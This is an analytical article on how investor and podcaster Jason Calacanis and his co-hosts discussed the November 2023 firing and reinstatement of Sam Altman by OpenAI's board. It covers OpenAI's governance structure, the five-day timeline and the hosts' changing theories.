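# Jason Calacanis on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

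## The five days at OpenAI, and where Calacanis stood

Jason Calacanis is an American startup investor who hosts the podcast *This Week in Startups* and co-hosts *All-In*, a weekly podcast, with three other investors. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later it agreed to take him back. Calacanis discussed the dismissal on air within hours and twice more in the next two weeks, trying to work out why the directors had acted and whether a nonprofit should control a company like this.

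### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders had also considered a government project and an ordinary venture-backed startup. They saw no realistic way to get a government project, and they did not want a single profit-seeking company to hold technology that powerful.

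In March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while keeping its mission first (OpenAI, 2019). So it set up a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit fixed in advance. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

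The nonprofit kept control through a wholly owned entity that managed the business, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to the mission ahead of any duty to make money for investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this, even if they lost their whole stake. Where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, only directors without a financial stake could vote. Altman held no equity directly, and OpenAI said his only interest was an indirect one through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run.

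Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Unlike investors in a normal startup, OpenAI's investors could not take board seats or vote directors out. A governance specialist at New York University told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, that the directors could in effect decide alone. Calacanis, like much of the press, said that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen describe a looser arrangement than ordinary ownership, in which Microsoft had a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered a certain part of its investment.

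Microsoft had another kind of hold over OpenAI, which trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, treated this dependence as the company's real weak point. Although the board could dismiss anyone, it needed Microsoft's computers and OpenAI's staff to run the company.

OpenAI has since replaced the capped-profit company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the arrangement announced in October 2025 made the business a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors.

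### The board

Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, chief executive.
- Greg Brockman, president and chairman of the board.
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist.

The other three were independent directors:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
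- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes the risks of advanced AI.

The board had eight members in 2019. One of them, the LinkedIn co-founder and investor Reid Hoffman, left in March 2023 because of potential conflicts of interest. In Platformer's view, the balance had by then shifted away from people with a business background. The smaller board had three insiders and three outsiders, so the outsiders, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, needed the vote of one of OpenAI's own executives. They got Sutskever's, and the four removed Altman.

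### 17 to 22 November

Altman learned of his firing on Friday 17 November, on a call that Sutskever had scheduled the evening before, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft heard about a minute before the public did. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, though it expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left the same day.

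On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, tried to calm the staff with a memo, quoted by Oreskovic (2023) in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. He attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not to "malfeasance" or anything to do with finances, business, safety, security or privacy. If he was right, most of the theories then going round were wrong, but the memo did not explain what Altman had failed to communicate. Meanwhile, investors were planning to press for Altman's return, reportedly with threats of lawsuits and of Microsoft withholding computing power, and Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company.

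By Sunday Altman was back in OpenAI's offices negotiating. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was among the executives pushing for his reinstatement. The talks collapsed that night, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear promptly wrote that Altman's removal "has been handled very badly", as Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) recorded. He also denied that the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Late the same night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

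That offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. On Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless every director stepped down, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. The Sun Journal reported that more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. The count reached 747 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

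Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the letter, in which employees alleged that the board had told OpenAI's leadership that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is one side's account of a private exchange, but it fits the papers the employees had signed, which put the mission ahead of their own stakes. Those stakes were large, and a pending secondary sale would have let employees sell existing holdings to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. A collapse of the company would have ended that sale. This doesn't make the signatures insincere, but it gave employees a reason to sign besides loyalty to Altman.

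Sutskever signed too. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that morning, and promised to do what he could to reunite the company. That left three directors holding out. Sources cited in RTÉ's *Timeline* said the board had also approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about merging the two companies and leading OpenAI.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, listed the new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director kept from the old board. Brockman also returned, but neither he nor Altman got a board seat. The return became official on 29 November, when OpenAI also gave Microsoft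 a non-voting observer on the board, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The public still did not know why the board had removed Altman, and the directors explained themselves only later. The hints that emerged during the five days conflicted. Sutskever told staff the removal was needed to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Some of them took this to mean that the company was moving too fast, and the New York Times reported that he had worried about that. Others looked for the reason in Altman's outside projects, which included a cryptocurrency venture and an attempt to raise billions for an AI chip company. Anyone who discussed the reasons on air that week was guessing, and Calacanis told his listeners more than once that he was.

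### Calacanis's interests in the matter

Calacanis talked about OpenAI as someone who makes his living from startups. Before that he had run a magazine and the technology site Engadget. In his first broadcast on the crisis, This Week in Startups' *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI, chaos ensues!* (2023), he tells listeners he has invested in one of that night's sponsors and sometimes invests in AI startups featured on the show. Thousands of young companies were building products on OpenAI's models at the time, so an investor like him had reason to care whether OpenAI survived.

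Near the start of the broadcast, he disclosed that he knew Altman "socially", though they were "not besties or anything", and that both had been scouts for Sequoia Capital. A scout is typically a founder who invests small sums of the venture firm's money in very young companies. When *All-In* interviewed Altman in 2024, Calacanis again mentioned that they were both part of the scout fund, and said he had heard that it turned a few million dollars into more than $200 million, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*.

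Sequoia was also an investor in OpenAI, and Mathews cited a report that it was negotiating behind the scenes that weekend as shareholders tried to bring Altman back. So Calacanis had past ties to both Altman and a firm that stood to lose from Altman's dismissal. In his disclaimer, he did not say whether he held any interest in OpenAI.

His tie to Elon Musk came up more casually. Part of the audience was listening on X, which Musk owned, and Calacanis said he was "going to talk to Elon" about how it sorts requests to speak. Musk had helped to found and fund OpenAI, left its board in February 2018, and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The remark is good evidence that Calacanis could reach Musk in November 2023, but not that he had a financial interest in xAI. If the friendship influenced his view of OpenAI, it probably made him more critical of the company, whereas his history with Altman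 and Sequoia worked in Altman's favour.

### The other voices and the recordings

Sunny Madra, his guest on the first night, ran the AI company Definitive Intelligence and reviewed new AI products with him every Monday. The other three hosts of *All-In* are also investors. Chamath Palihapitiya is a former Facebook executive who founded the investment firm Social Capital. David Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. David Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, which sold weather insurance and data to farmers, and later The Production Board, which builds and funds science companies.

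Most of what Calacanis said about the crisis as it unfolded is in three recordings:

- **17 November 2023:** *This Week in Startups*, episode 1851, with Madra. It went out live on the evening of the dismissal and runs for about an hour. This Week in Startups lists the video version under 18 November.
- **20 November 2023:** *This Week in Startups*, episode 1852, with Madra and Sacks. The show published it on 21 November as *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023). It ends with predictions, among them a "Return of the King", so the speakers did not yet know that Altman would be back.
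- **1 December 2023:** *All-In*, episode 155, All-In Podcast's *In conversation with Tucker Carlson, plus OpenAI chaos explained*. The release date comes from All-In Predictions, a site that tracks the hosts' forecasts. OpenAI comes up only after an hour and forty minutes, most of it an interview with Carlson, the former Fox News host. By then the hosts knew how the crisis had ended.

Software produced the transcripts of these conversations, and they contain errors. In the transcript of the first broadcast, Calacanis appears as "Calcadas" and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, appear as "Larian Sergei". That transcript has no speaker labels, so readers have to infer who is talking from the content. The man who gets a text from "my co-founder" about OpenAI's billing, for example, is presumably Madra. Other transcripts have speaker labels, but these are sometimes wrong. This is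 a real risk with *All-In*, where four hosts interrupt one another and often agree.

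## The first reactions, 17 to 20 November 2023

Calacanis went live with Sunny Madra within hours of OpenAI's announcement, and news of Greg Brockman's resignation came in during the first few minutes. Late in the show, about 2,000 people were watching on YouTube and 5,700 were listening on X. He took questions from both audiences.

To convey the size of the news, he compared it to Google firing Larry Page, with Sergey Brin quitting moments later. The comparison conveys the shock but misrepresents the balance of power, because Page and Brin controlled Google through their shares. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) pointed out that day that Google couldn't have fired them, whereas OpenAI's board needed only a vote to remove Altman, who owned none of the company.

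Calacanis refused to discuss unverified allegations about Altman's personal conduct. When a listener suggested that such a dramatic firing usually means personal misbehaviour, he agreed this was possible but saw no point in guessing without information. The odds he gave that evening did not include this explanation.

### "No conflict, no interest"

The hosts had little to go on except the board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Madra listed the things that made OpenAI complicated, and Calacanis boiled his list down to three possible causes and added a fourth:

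- **Training data:** what OpenAI had used to train its models.
- **Security:** a breach that Altman had played down or kept from the board.
- **Ownership:** who held shares, and how the nonprofit and the business fitted together.
- **Deal-making:** Altman's investments and partnerships outside OpenAI.

The security theory drew on real incidents. Madra recalled a leak of users' information around March. More recently, people had read private material that others had put into GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched that month. Microsoft had kept its staff away from OpenAI's tools for a time, which Madra took as a precaution. Neither man had any evidence that Altman had hidden a breach.

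Altman had told Congress that he held no shares in OpenAI. Calacanis speculated that this could be literally true even if a fund or foundation that Altman controlled held some. Madra was doubtful, saying that OpenAI had few enough shareholders for its lawyers to check every one, and that they would have told Altman to be careful. Altman did have an indirect interest through the Y Combinator fund, which is at least the kind of holding Calacanis had in mind.

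But deal-making was his favourite, and he explained it with a Silicon Valley saying, "no conflict, no interest". The idea is that anyone well connected enough to be worth dealing with will have conflicts of interest. He used himself as an example on This Week in Startups. He might be a passive investor in 24 venture funds and put his own money into a startup, then find that one of the funds had backed its competitor. He would then have money in both companies, though nobody had done anything wrong.

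Calacanis then applied this to Altman. He said he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI had given many startups, including Y Combinator ones, preferential access to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. If Altman had a stake in one of those startups, Calacanis saw that as a conflict of interest. He thought it was a very good conflict to have and perfectly legal, but probably unfair to startups without the access. He also mentioned Altman's backing of Humane, which was launching an AI device, and Altman's reported talks with the designer Jony Ive about another device that might compete with it.

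Madra added that conflicts could have piled up faster than Altman could disclose them. This fits the board's wording quite well, since a chief executive could fail to be "consistently candid" without lying. If the board did fire its most valuable executive over conflicts that Silicon Valley tolerates, part of the reason may be that it had none of the venture investors who usually sit on startup boards, which Madra also noticed. The saying describes how investors behave, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to a charitable mission and no particular reason to find Altman's conflicts normal.

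The two men also discussed some less likely theories. OpenAI had emailed some customers that day asking them to pay for API use in advance, which raised the question of whether it was running out of money. They found this hard to believe of a company that had raised $10 billion. A viewer proposed that OpenAI had achieved AGI and hidden it from the board. Calacanis said this would make a great movie, but he didn't think anyone was close to AGI, though he expected it within three to ten years. He also said that a board that found out would want to keep the people responsible rather than fire them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a board that distrusted Altman with AGI would have had good reason to remove him.

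Calacanis put the chance that conflicts of interest caused the crisis at 80 per cent, then settled on 70. He gave 20 per cent to the cover-up of a security breach and 10 per cent to something he hadn't thought of.

### The "Frankenstein structure"

Earlier in the show the hosts had read out an anonymous Reddit post, supposedly by someone close to the company. It alleged that Altman had rushed products out without enough safety review, and that the board had found his plan for a GPT store with revenue sharing unacceptable. Calacanis put some of this down to jealousy and called the post "cap", slang for a lie.

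Then the technology journalist Kara Swisher reported something similar. In posts reproduced in Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, she wrote that Altman's push for profit and speed was at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. One of her sources, on Altman's side, called the firing a coup, and another thought it was right. Her report deserved more weight than the Reddit post because she had sources and the post was anonymous. The hosts noticed the similarity, but it doesn't show that the Reddit poster was an insider.

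Calacanis then turned from Altman's private deals to how OpenAI was set up. He argued that people who build companies should be open about being capitalists and pay tax when they sell their shares. He said OpenAI had made a "Frankenstein corporate structure" by putting a nonprofit on top of a business.

Part of his objection concerned tax. He recalled Elon Musk asking why everyone wouldn't start a nonprofit, turn it into a business and make money untaxed. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in the secondary sale, and Calacanis wondered whether someone had interpreted the law too generously. But he didn't name any tax that OpenAI had avoided, and he said he hadn't asked lawyers when he looked into such structures himself.

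Calacanis also imagined how legal risk could have turned the directors against Altman. In his scenario, the independent directors seek legal advice. OpenAI's original lawyers tell them that they had urged caution and Altman had gone ahead anyway. Other lawyers warn that the directors could face years of lawsuits, or even jail. At that point, he said, people "flip" to protect themselves.

It is a plausible account of how frightened directors behave, but he had no evidence that OpenAI's directors had received such advice. Lightcap's memo the next day also counts against it. Investors reportedly threatened to sue the directors over Altman's firing, which makes it less likely that they fired him to avoid litigation.

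Calacanis had three other organizations in mind when he criticised OpenAI's governance. The closest was Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the corporation behind the Firefox browser. Platformer also compared OpenAI to Mozilla, and to the Signal Foundation, which owns the company that runs the Signal messaging app. Calacanis guessed that Mozilla had spent tens of millions of dollars on legal bills over a decade, trying to manage a nonprofit that earned hundreds of millions from a search deal with Google.

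The Mozilla case supports his point that such structures are complicated and perhaps expensive, although the figure was his own guess. It doesn't show that they fall apart, because Firefox had by then lasted many years under one. Mozilla also had no outside investors waiting for a return and no staff about to sell stakes in an $86 billion company, the two groups that fought OpenAI's board that weekend.

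He also drew comparisons with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had gone to prison for fraud. He said he was not accusing OpenAI of fraud. He said that FTX had no board and that Theranos's board had elderly former generals who knew nothing about blood chemistry. Both cases show how little protection a missing or ignorant board offers against a founder. OpenAI had nearly the opposite problem, since its board included the company's chief scientist and used its power to remove the chief executive. FTX and Theranos were also profit-seeking companies, so their failures are not evidence against nonprofit control.

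Calacanis first split 80 per cent of the odds evenly between the structure and conflicts, but by the end of the show he had moved another 10 points to the structure. Madra was far more certain, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually best.

| Explanation | Calacanis, first odds | Calacanis, final odds | Madra |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frankenstein structure" | no separate figure | 50% | 90% |
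| Conflicts of interest and deal-making | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Security breach | 20% | 10% | part of "everything else" |
| Something else | 10% | 10% | 5% for everything else |

This is a big change for one evening. Suppose his original 10 per cent for "something else" included the structure. He would then have considered conflicts at least seven times as likely as the structure, but by the end he favoured the structure by five to three. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, that shift would require evidence nearly twelve times as likely if the structure was the cause as if conflicts were. Swisher's posts were useful evidence, but hardly that strong.

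More probably, he had been including some of the structural problems when he said "conflicts". One of the hosts did say they had held from the beginning that the structure was "rife with conflict". But the word covered two different problems. If Altman failed to disclose private deals, the board needed better disclosure rules or a different chief executive. If the nonprofit and the business had different goals, replacing Altman would not fix that.

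*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman fired as CEO*, an issue of the show's newsletter, TWiST Ticker, summarised the discussion as speculation about "no conflict, no interest". That was Calacanis's earlier answer, but by the end it was no longer his leading theory.

### What Calacanis expected to happen

Calacanis guessed at how the board had voted. He assumed that Altman was excluded, leaving five directors, and that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever both backed Altman, so he concluded that all three independent directors had voted against Altman. This surprised him in the case of Adam D'Angelo, whom he would have expected to be loyal, and he said he didn't know how the other two were connected to Altman. Brockman contradicted the guess about Sutskever the same night. In a post reported by Fortune (2023), he wrote that Sutskever had told Altman he was fired, in a video meeting that Brockman did not attend.

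Calacanis "guaranteed" that all the details would be out within 72 hours. He also predicted that Altman and Brockman would announce $10 billion from a sovereign wealth fund, probably by Monday. Swisher also expected Altman to have a new company by Monday. Calacanis thought little could legally stop them, since California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements and he doubted that a chief executive without equity had much of an employment contract.

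He was less worried about OpenAI itself. He said losing the founders was "obviously disastrous", but Altman was the figurehead and dealmaker, and OpenAI already had its deals. He thought Altman's departure would have been a gigantic loss two years earlier but probably wouldn't hurt the company in the short to medium term. In the long run, OpenAI would miss Altman's strategy and negotiating. Calacanis considered Brockman a big loss because he still wrote code, and Madra pointed out that Brockman had posted about fixing a bug only days before.

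He based this confidence on a rough estimate of OpenAI's income. Two million subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in about $480 million a year, and he assumed that API customers paid about as much again. He reasoned that with a billion dollars in revenue and 300 people, OpenAI must be close to profitable. But OpenAI had roughly 770 employees, more than twice his figure, and he left out the cost of servers, a huge expense for a company that trains and runs large AI models.

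It's also hard to reconcile with his prediction about the AI race. Calacanis estimated OpenAI's lead at 18 months, though he thought most people would say a year, and he expected the firing to cut it to nine months. Losing half its lead would do serious short-term harm to a company whose value depended on being ahead.

Madra expected Google to benefit first and Microsoft next, because Microsoft would rather negotiate with almost anyone than with Altman. Calacanis imagined Microsoft using the power vacuum to buy OpenAI. When they discussed whether regulators would allow the purchase, one of them (the transcript doesn't make clear which) suggested that Microsoft could take the code, the models and the staff without buying the company. Two days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, which Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* called a phenomenal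 outcome for Microsoft.

### The second episode, 20 November

David Sacks had made his demands public before he joined Calacanis and Madra on Monday. Lichtenberg (2023) quoted them in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Sacks wanted OpenAI to reinstate Altman, fill the board with founders and investors who had "skin in the game", and turn the nonprofit into a C-corp, the ordinary form of American corporation. He also wanted Musk to receive shares for his early donations.

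No post by Calacanis on X about the cause of the firing or OpenAI's structure has surfaced from 17 to 30 November. There are only written summaries of the 20 November episode, and they don't identify who said what, except for Sacks's explanation of why the crisis was unprecedented in Silicon Valley. But they show what the three men discussed and how far the conversation had moved on since Friday.

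By now the discussion was more about the damage the board had done than about why it had acted. The summary published by This Week in Startups describes the loss of value as unprecedented in Silicon Valley and on a par with the firing of Steve Jobs and the Theranos scandal. The show also released a one-minute clip, *The Firiing of Sam Altman and the destruction of OpenAI equity value* (2023). The concern was reasonable, because if most of the staff left for Microsoft, investors in the secondary sale would have little left to buy.

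Comparisons to Steve Jobs were common that weekend. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) also made one, recalling that Jobs and Apple had parted ways in 1985, more than a decade before he returned. Apple is a good precedent for a company losing its public face, but it was an ordinary corporation with shareholders, which shows that a founder can be pushed out without a nonprofit board.

The summary also mentions employees on visas, whose right to stay in the country depended on their jobs. Some might have been unable to leave OpenAI, which made the threatened walkout riskier for them than for their colleagues.

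The episode then turned to how the board could have handled the dismissal better, a question Calacanis and Madra had partly answered on Friday. Madra had contrasted the sudden firing with Uber, where dealing with problems at the top had taken close to a year and involved outside firms and lawyers. Calacanis had thought it stupid to release the news on a Friday to avoid attention, since journalists would resent it and everyone would have the weekend to talk about it. He had allowed that the board might have kept its statement vague to protect itself from lawsuits.

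According to the This Week in Startups notes, the speakers also discussed Altman's "misaligned incentives packages (or lack thereof)". The usual worry is that a chief executive with no shares gains nothing directly when the company does well, and so has more reason to look for money elsewhere. This would connect Altman's lack of equity to the outside deals that had bothered Calacanis on Friday, when he called it "weird" that Altman made so many deals while owning nothing in OpenAI. OpenAI was designed around the opposite worry, that people with a financial stake would put profit ahead of the mission. Shares might have tied Altman more closely to the business, but they would also have given him a personal reason to resist the nonprofit whenever the two conflicted.

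Calacanis next advised against trying to "innovate on corporate structure" and recommended Silicon Valley's "battle-tested" standard one. Under that structure, directors answer to the shareholders, everyone knows roughly what they are getting, and lawyers have seen most of the disputes before. This is sensible advice for a typical startup, but OpenAI's founders had already considered and rejected an ordinary startup structure. Anyone recommending it to them also had to explain how it would protect the mission, or argue that the mission didn't need protecting.

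The rest of the hour covered predictions and startups that relied on OpenAI's models. The notes call the crisis a "brutal momentum killer" for OpenAI, a much gloomier judgement than Calacanis's on Friday. Since Friday, most of the staff had threatened to leave. He and Madra had discussed that possibility that day, but he had left it out of his reassuring estimate. They considered both Altman's return and a mass exodus as possible outcomes.

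## The All-In discussion of 1 December 2023

*All-In* took a week off during the crisis, so its four hosts didn't discuss it together until Altman was back in charge. Calacanis said Altman had returned "just yesterday", and the return became official on 29 November, so they probably recorded the conversation on the 30th. Calacanis wanted to treat the story as a finished play in three acts: the firing, a week of chaos and the return. Palihapitiya thought they were still near the end of the second act, since nobody had fully explained why the board fired Altman.

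Some lines are hard to attribute. All-In Predictions credits Calacanis with saying the epilogue was "about to drop", but the transcript in Fireflies' *All-In Podcast E155* credits Friedberg. Friedberg is the more likely speaker, because Calacanis answers the remark. Fireflies also labels Sacks's words "Tucker Carlson", although the interview with Carlson was over and the other hosts address the speaker as Sacks.

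Calacanis mostly moderated, while Sacks did most of the explaining. Calacanis often suggested a theory by asking a question, or agreed with someone in half a sentence. He explained his own view at most length near the end, when he argued that companies work best if everyone in them owns shares.

### Q* and the chip company

Calacanis began with the explanations then circulating. One was that Altman had kept a technical breakthrough from the board. Another was his dealmaking in the Middle East and with Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Calacanis also brought up posts on the message board 4chan about an AI that could break encryption, which he called "pure speculation". He put all this to Friedberg, who let Sacks answer.

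Sacks started from a Reuters report that the board had received a letter, a few days before the firing, raising concerns about Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. Language models, which predict the next word, had been poor at mathematics. Q* could supposedly solve only grade-school problems, but very accurately, and Sacks said more computing power would improve it. Since physics, chemistry and cryptography all depend on mathematics, he saw Q* as a major step towards AGI.

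He then connected it to Altman's attempt to raise billions in the Middle East for a company that would make specialized chips. Sacks didn't think the timing was a coincidence, and guessed that the chips might run models like Q*. In his account, Sutskever panicked at the prospect of scaling up the new technique, and the other directors were already uneasy about how many outside projects Altman had.

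Calacanis accepted this almost completely. He said it "locks the puzzle pieces in place" and matched the board's complaint that Altman had not been forthcoming. Two weeks earlier he had said that a secret AGI would make a great movie, and had given the "Frankenstein structure" even odds of being the cause. He gave no new odds this time, but he had moved a long way towards an explanation he had once found fanciful. He wasn't flatly contradicting himself, because Q* was a much smaller claim than AGI.

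The board's phrase "not consistently candid" fit this theory and Calacanis's earlier ones, because it could describe a chief executive who kept quiet about side deals, a security breach or a research result. The phrase therefore gave him little reason to prefer one explanation to another. The link between Q* and the chip company was weaker than the rest of the theory, because Sacks inferred it from the timing.

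Toner (2023), one of the directors, had given a different explanation when she resigned from the board, the day before the hosts apparently recorded. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. None of the hosts mentioned her statement. She had her own reputation to defend, but she had taken part in the decision, whereas Sacks was working from press reports. Her account is evidence against the idea that the directors panicked over Q*, though it is consistent with their complaining that Altman had told them too little about it.

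It agrees better with the other half of Sacks's theory, the outside deals. Calacanis thought the directors could have handled those in "a very simple discussion", by asking Altman to tell them before he made a deal. Palihapitiya agreed that a board had milder options, such as putting an executive on a formal improvement plan. This criticism is fair if the directors had never raised the problem. But on 17 November Calacanis had apparently taken the word "consistently" to mean that it might be the second, third or fourth time, in which case the directors might already have tried a simple discussion without success.

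Friedberg was the most cautious of the four. When Calacanis asked him what Q* could mean for science, he replied that he didn't know enough to say. He mentioned an article from that morning about houses Altman had bought. He expected people to keep digging into Altman's affairs because the board had explained so little, and he found this unfortunate because he cared more about the technology than about the people.

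### The directors

When Sacks remarked that the directors hadn't thought the firing through, Calacanis replied, "It's not a professional board". Sacks began to make an exception for Adam D'Angelo, but Calacanis interrupted to bring up "the other two". Sacks said they came from nonprofits and were "not very familiar", without completing the thought. The nonprofit description fit Toner, who worked at a university research centre, but not McCauley, who was a technology entrepreneur.

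It is hard to blame the firing on inexperience, because D'Angelo, an experienced technology executive, voted for it with Toner and McCauley. Palihapitiya, who had worked with D'Angelo at Facebook, called him "the best of the best" and said he was not irrational or emotional. To Palihapitiya, D'Angelo's vote suggested that the board had a serious reason for its decision. Calacanis had been surprised on 17 November that D'Angelo might turn against Altman, but he now left D'Angelo out of the criticism and did not ask what had persuaded him.

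His view of Sutskever had changed more. On the first night he assumed that Sutskever had backed Altman. Now he spoke of "Ilya and the nonprofit" as one side of the conflict and went along with Sacks's description of Sutskever as a scientist alarmed by his own company's progress. Neither he nor the others attacked Sutskever's character. Palihapitiya repeated Elon Musk's view that Sutskever was extremely moral. Sacks doubted that Sutskever had changed sides for money and thought he had realized that the firing was destroying OpenAI.

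Calacanis said very little about Toner in these conversations, and nobody mentioned effective altruism in either one. Toner appears in the 17 November transcript only in a list of directors, and she isn't named in the *All-In* segment. Notes for the 20 November episode refer to "the board's failure" without naming a director, but no transcript of that episode has been found. No posts by Calacanis on X about Toner or effective altruism have been found from November or December 2023 either. He may have discussed them elsewhere.

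Other investors were blunter. Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, attacked the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in The Information's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He also wrote that a fancy title like Toner's could give a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. Calacanis more or less shared the second complaint, but there is no evidence he shared the first. He came closest on 17 November, when he dismissed B corporations, companies that commit to social goals as well as profit, as "silliness", but his scorn was for mixing charity with business, regardless of the beliefs behind the charity.

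He also described OpenAI as two organizations running in parallel. Although he criticized the directors, he conceded that firing Altman might have been the right decision for the nonprofit. He said it was the wrong one for the company, whose employees were about to receive billions of dollars in the secondary sale, because a company should move fast and release products.

Sacks made a slight correction, pointing out that the nonprofit governed the company. The directors' first duty was therefore to the nonprofit's mission. If firing Altman was right for the nonprofit, they had done their job, and the harm to employees' stakes was a risk the employees had accepted in writing. Calacanis could still reply that the decision was bad for the nonprofit too, because driving its staff to Microsoft would make it lose influence over the technology it was supposed to guide.

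### The failure to explain

Sacks argued that the board was incompetent whether or not it had a good reason for firing Altman. He said a board should never fire a successful founder without a "smoking gun", and that if this board had one, it should have made the evidence public. With each day of silence, more people concluded that there was none. He guessed that the directors had reasons they believed in, which came from Sutskever's ideas about AI safety. If so, he thought they should have written a manifesto.

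Calacanis agreed, and asked why they hadn't explained themselves, if only to protect their own reputations. He had expected the reasons to come out within 72 hours and found it "crazy" that they still hadn't. On the first night he had been more forgiving, suggesting that fear of lawsuits might explain a vague statement.

Few observers defended the board's communication. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported a consensus that the directors had overreached and explained themselves terribly, and largely agreed with it. During the crisis, however, Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* had argued for patience, noting that these directors weren't the first people to question Altman's integrity. Such doubts weaken Sacks's test, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive through many small evasions, none of them a smoking gun. The board would still owe people an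 explanation, but it would be long and easy to dispute.

Palihapitiya advised other boards to give employees the evidence and let them decide whether to stay. Otherwise, he said, they would fill in the blanks with conspiracy theories. This was better advice than demanding a smoking gun, because it addresses the employees, whose reaction decided the outcome at OpenAI.

He also worried for the new directors. He said he had told friends on OpenAI's board, whom he didn't name, to hire good lawyers and get plenty of liability insurance. He gave the example of Facebook, where he and Mark Zuckerberg had signed papers moving the company's intellectual property to an Irish subsidiary. Six or seven years later, the American tax authority argued that Facebook had misvalued the property and owed billions. Calacanis had raised the possibility of a tax problem at OpenAI on 17 November but couldn't say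 what it might be. The Facebook case showed that a government could reopen such a deal years later, but it wasn't evidence that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### What the employees wanted

Palihapitiya attributed Altman's return to money. Without Altman, he said, the company's value would collapse and the secondary sale would fall through, so the employees made the rational choice and brought him back. Calacanis agreed, joking "It's amazing what a secondary will do to the troops" as the others laughed about the identical slogans and heart emojis that OpenAI's staff had posted.

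Sacks thought Altman had run a "textbook" counter-coup. He took the staff's affectionate-sounding slogan, that OpenAI was nothing without them, as a threat to leave and start again at Microsoft. Palihapitiya joked that the slogan was also a spreadsheet formula, and Friedberg added that the formula put the value of the enterprise at zero.

Friedberg thought the employees' victory was the biggest takeaway. They had told a board what they wanted and got it, and he wondered whether workers at other companies would try the same. He compared it to Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter, which had made other executives consider deeper cuts. Sacks replied that the tactic wasn't new and that boards usually give way when more than 90 per cent of the staff threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees also had unusual advantages, since Microsoft had offered to hire them and a large payout depended on the outcome.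 Workers without a rich company ready to hire them would find it harder to do the same.

Sacks concluded that no board could ever fire Altman again. Calacanis said only that "it would take a lot". He asked whether Altman would now turn OpenAI into an ordinary business, give the nonprofit some of the equity and "clean up the original sin". Sacks expected this to cause tax problems but thought Altman would get control of the nonprofit anyway.

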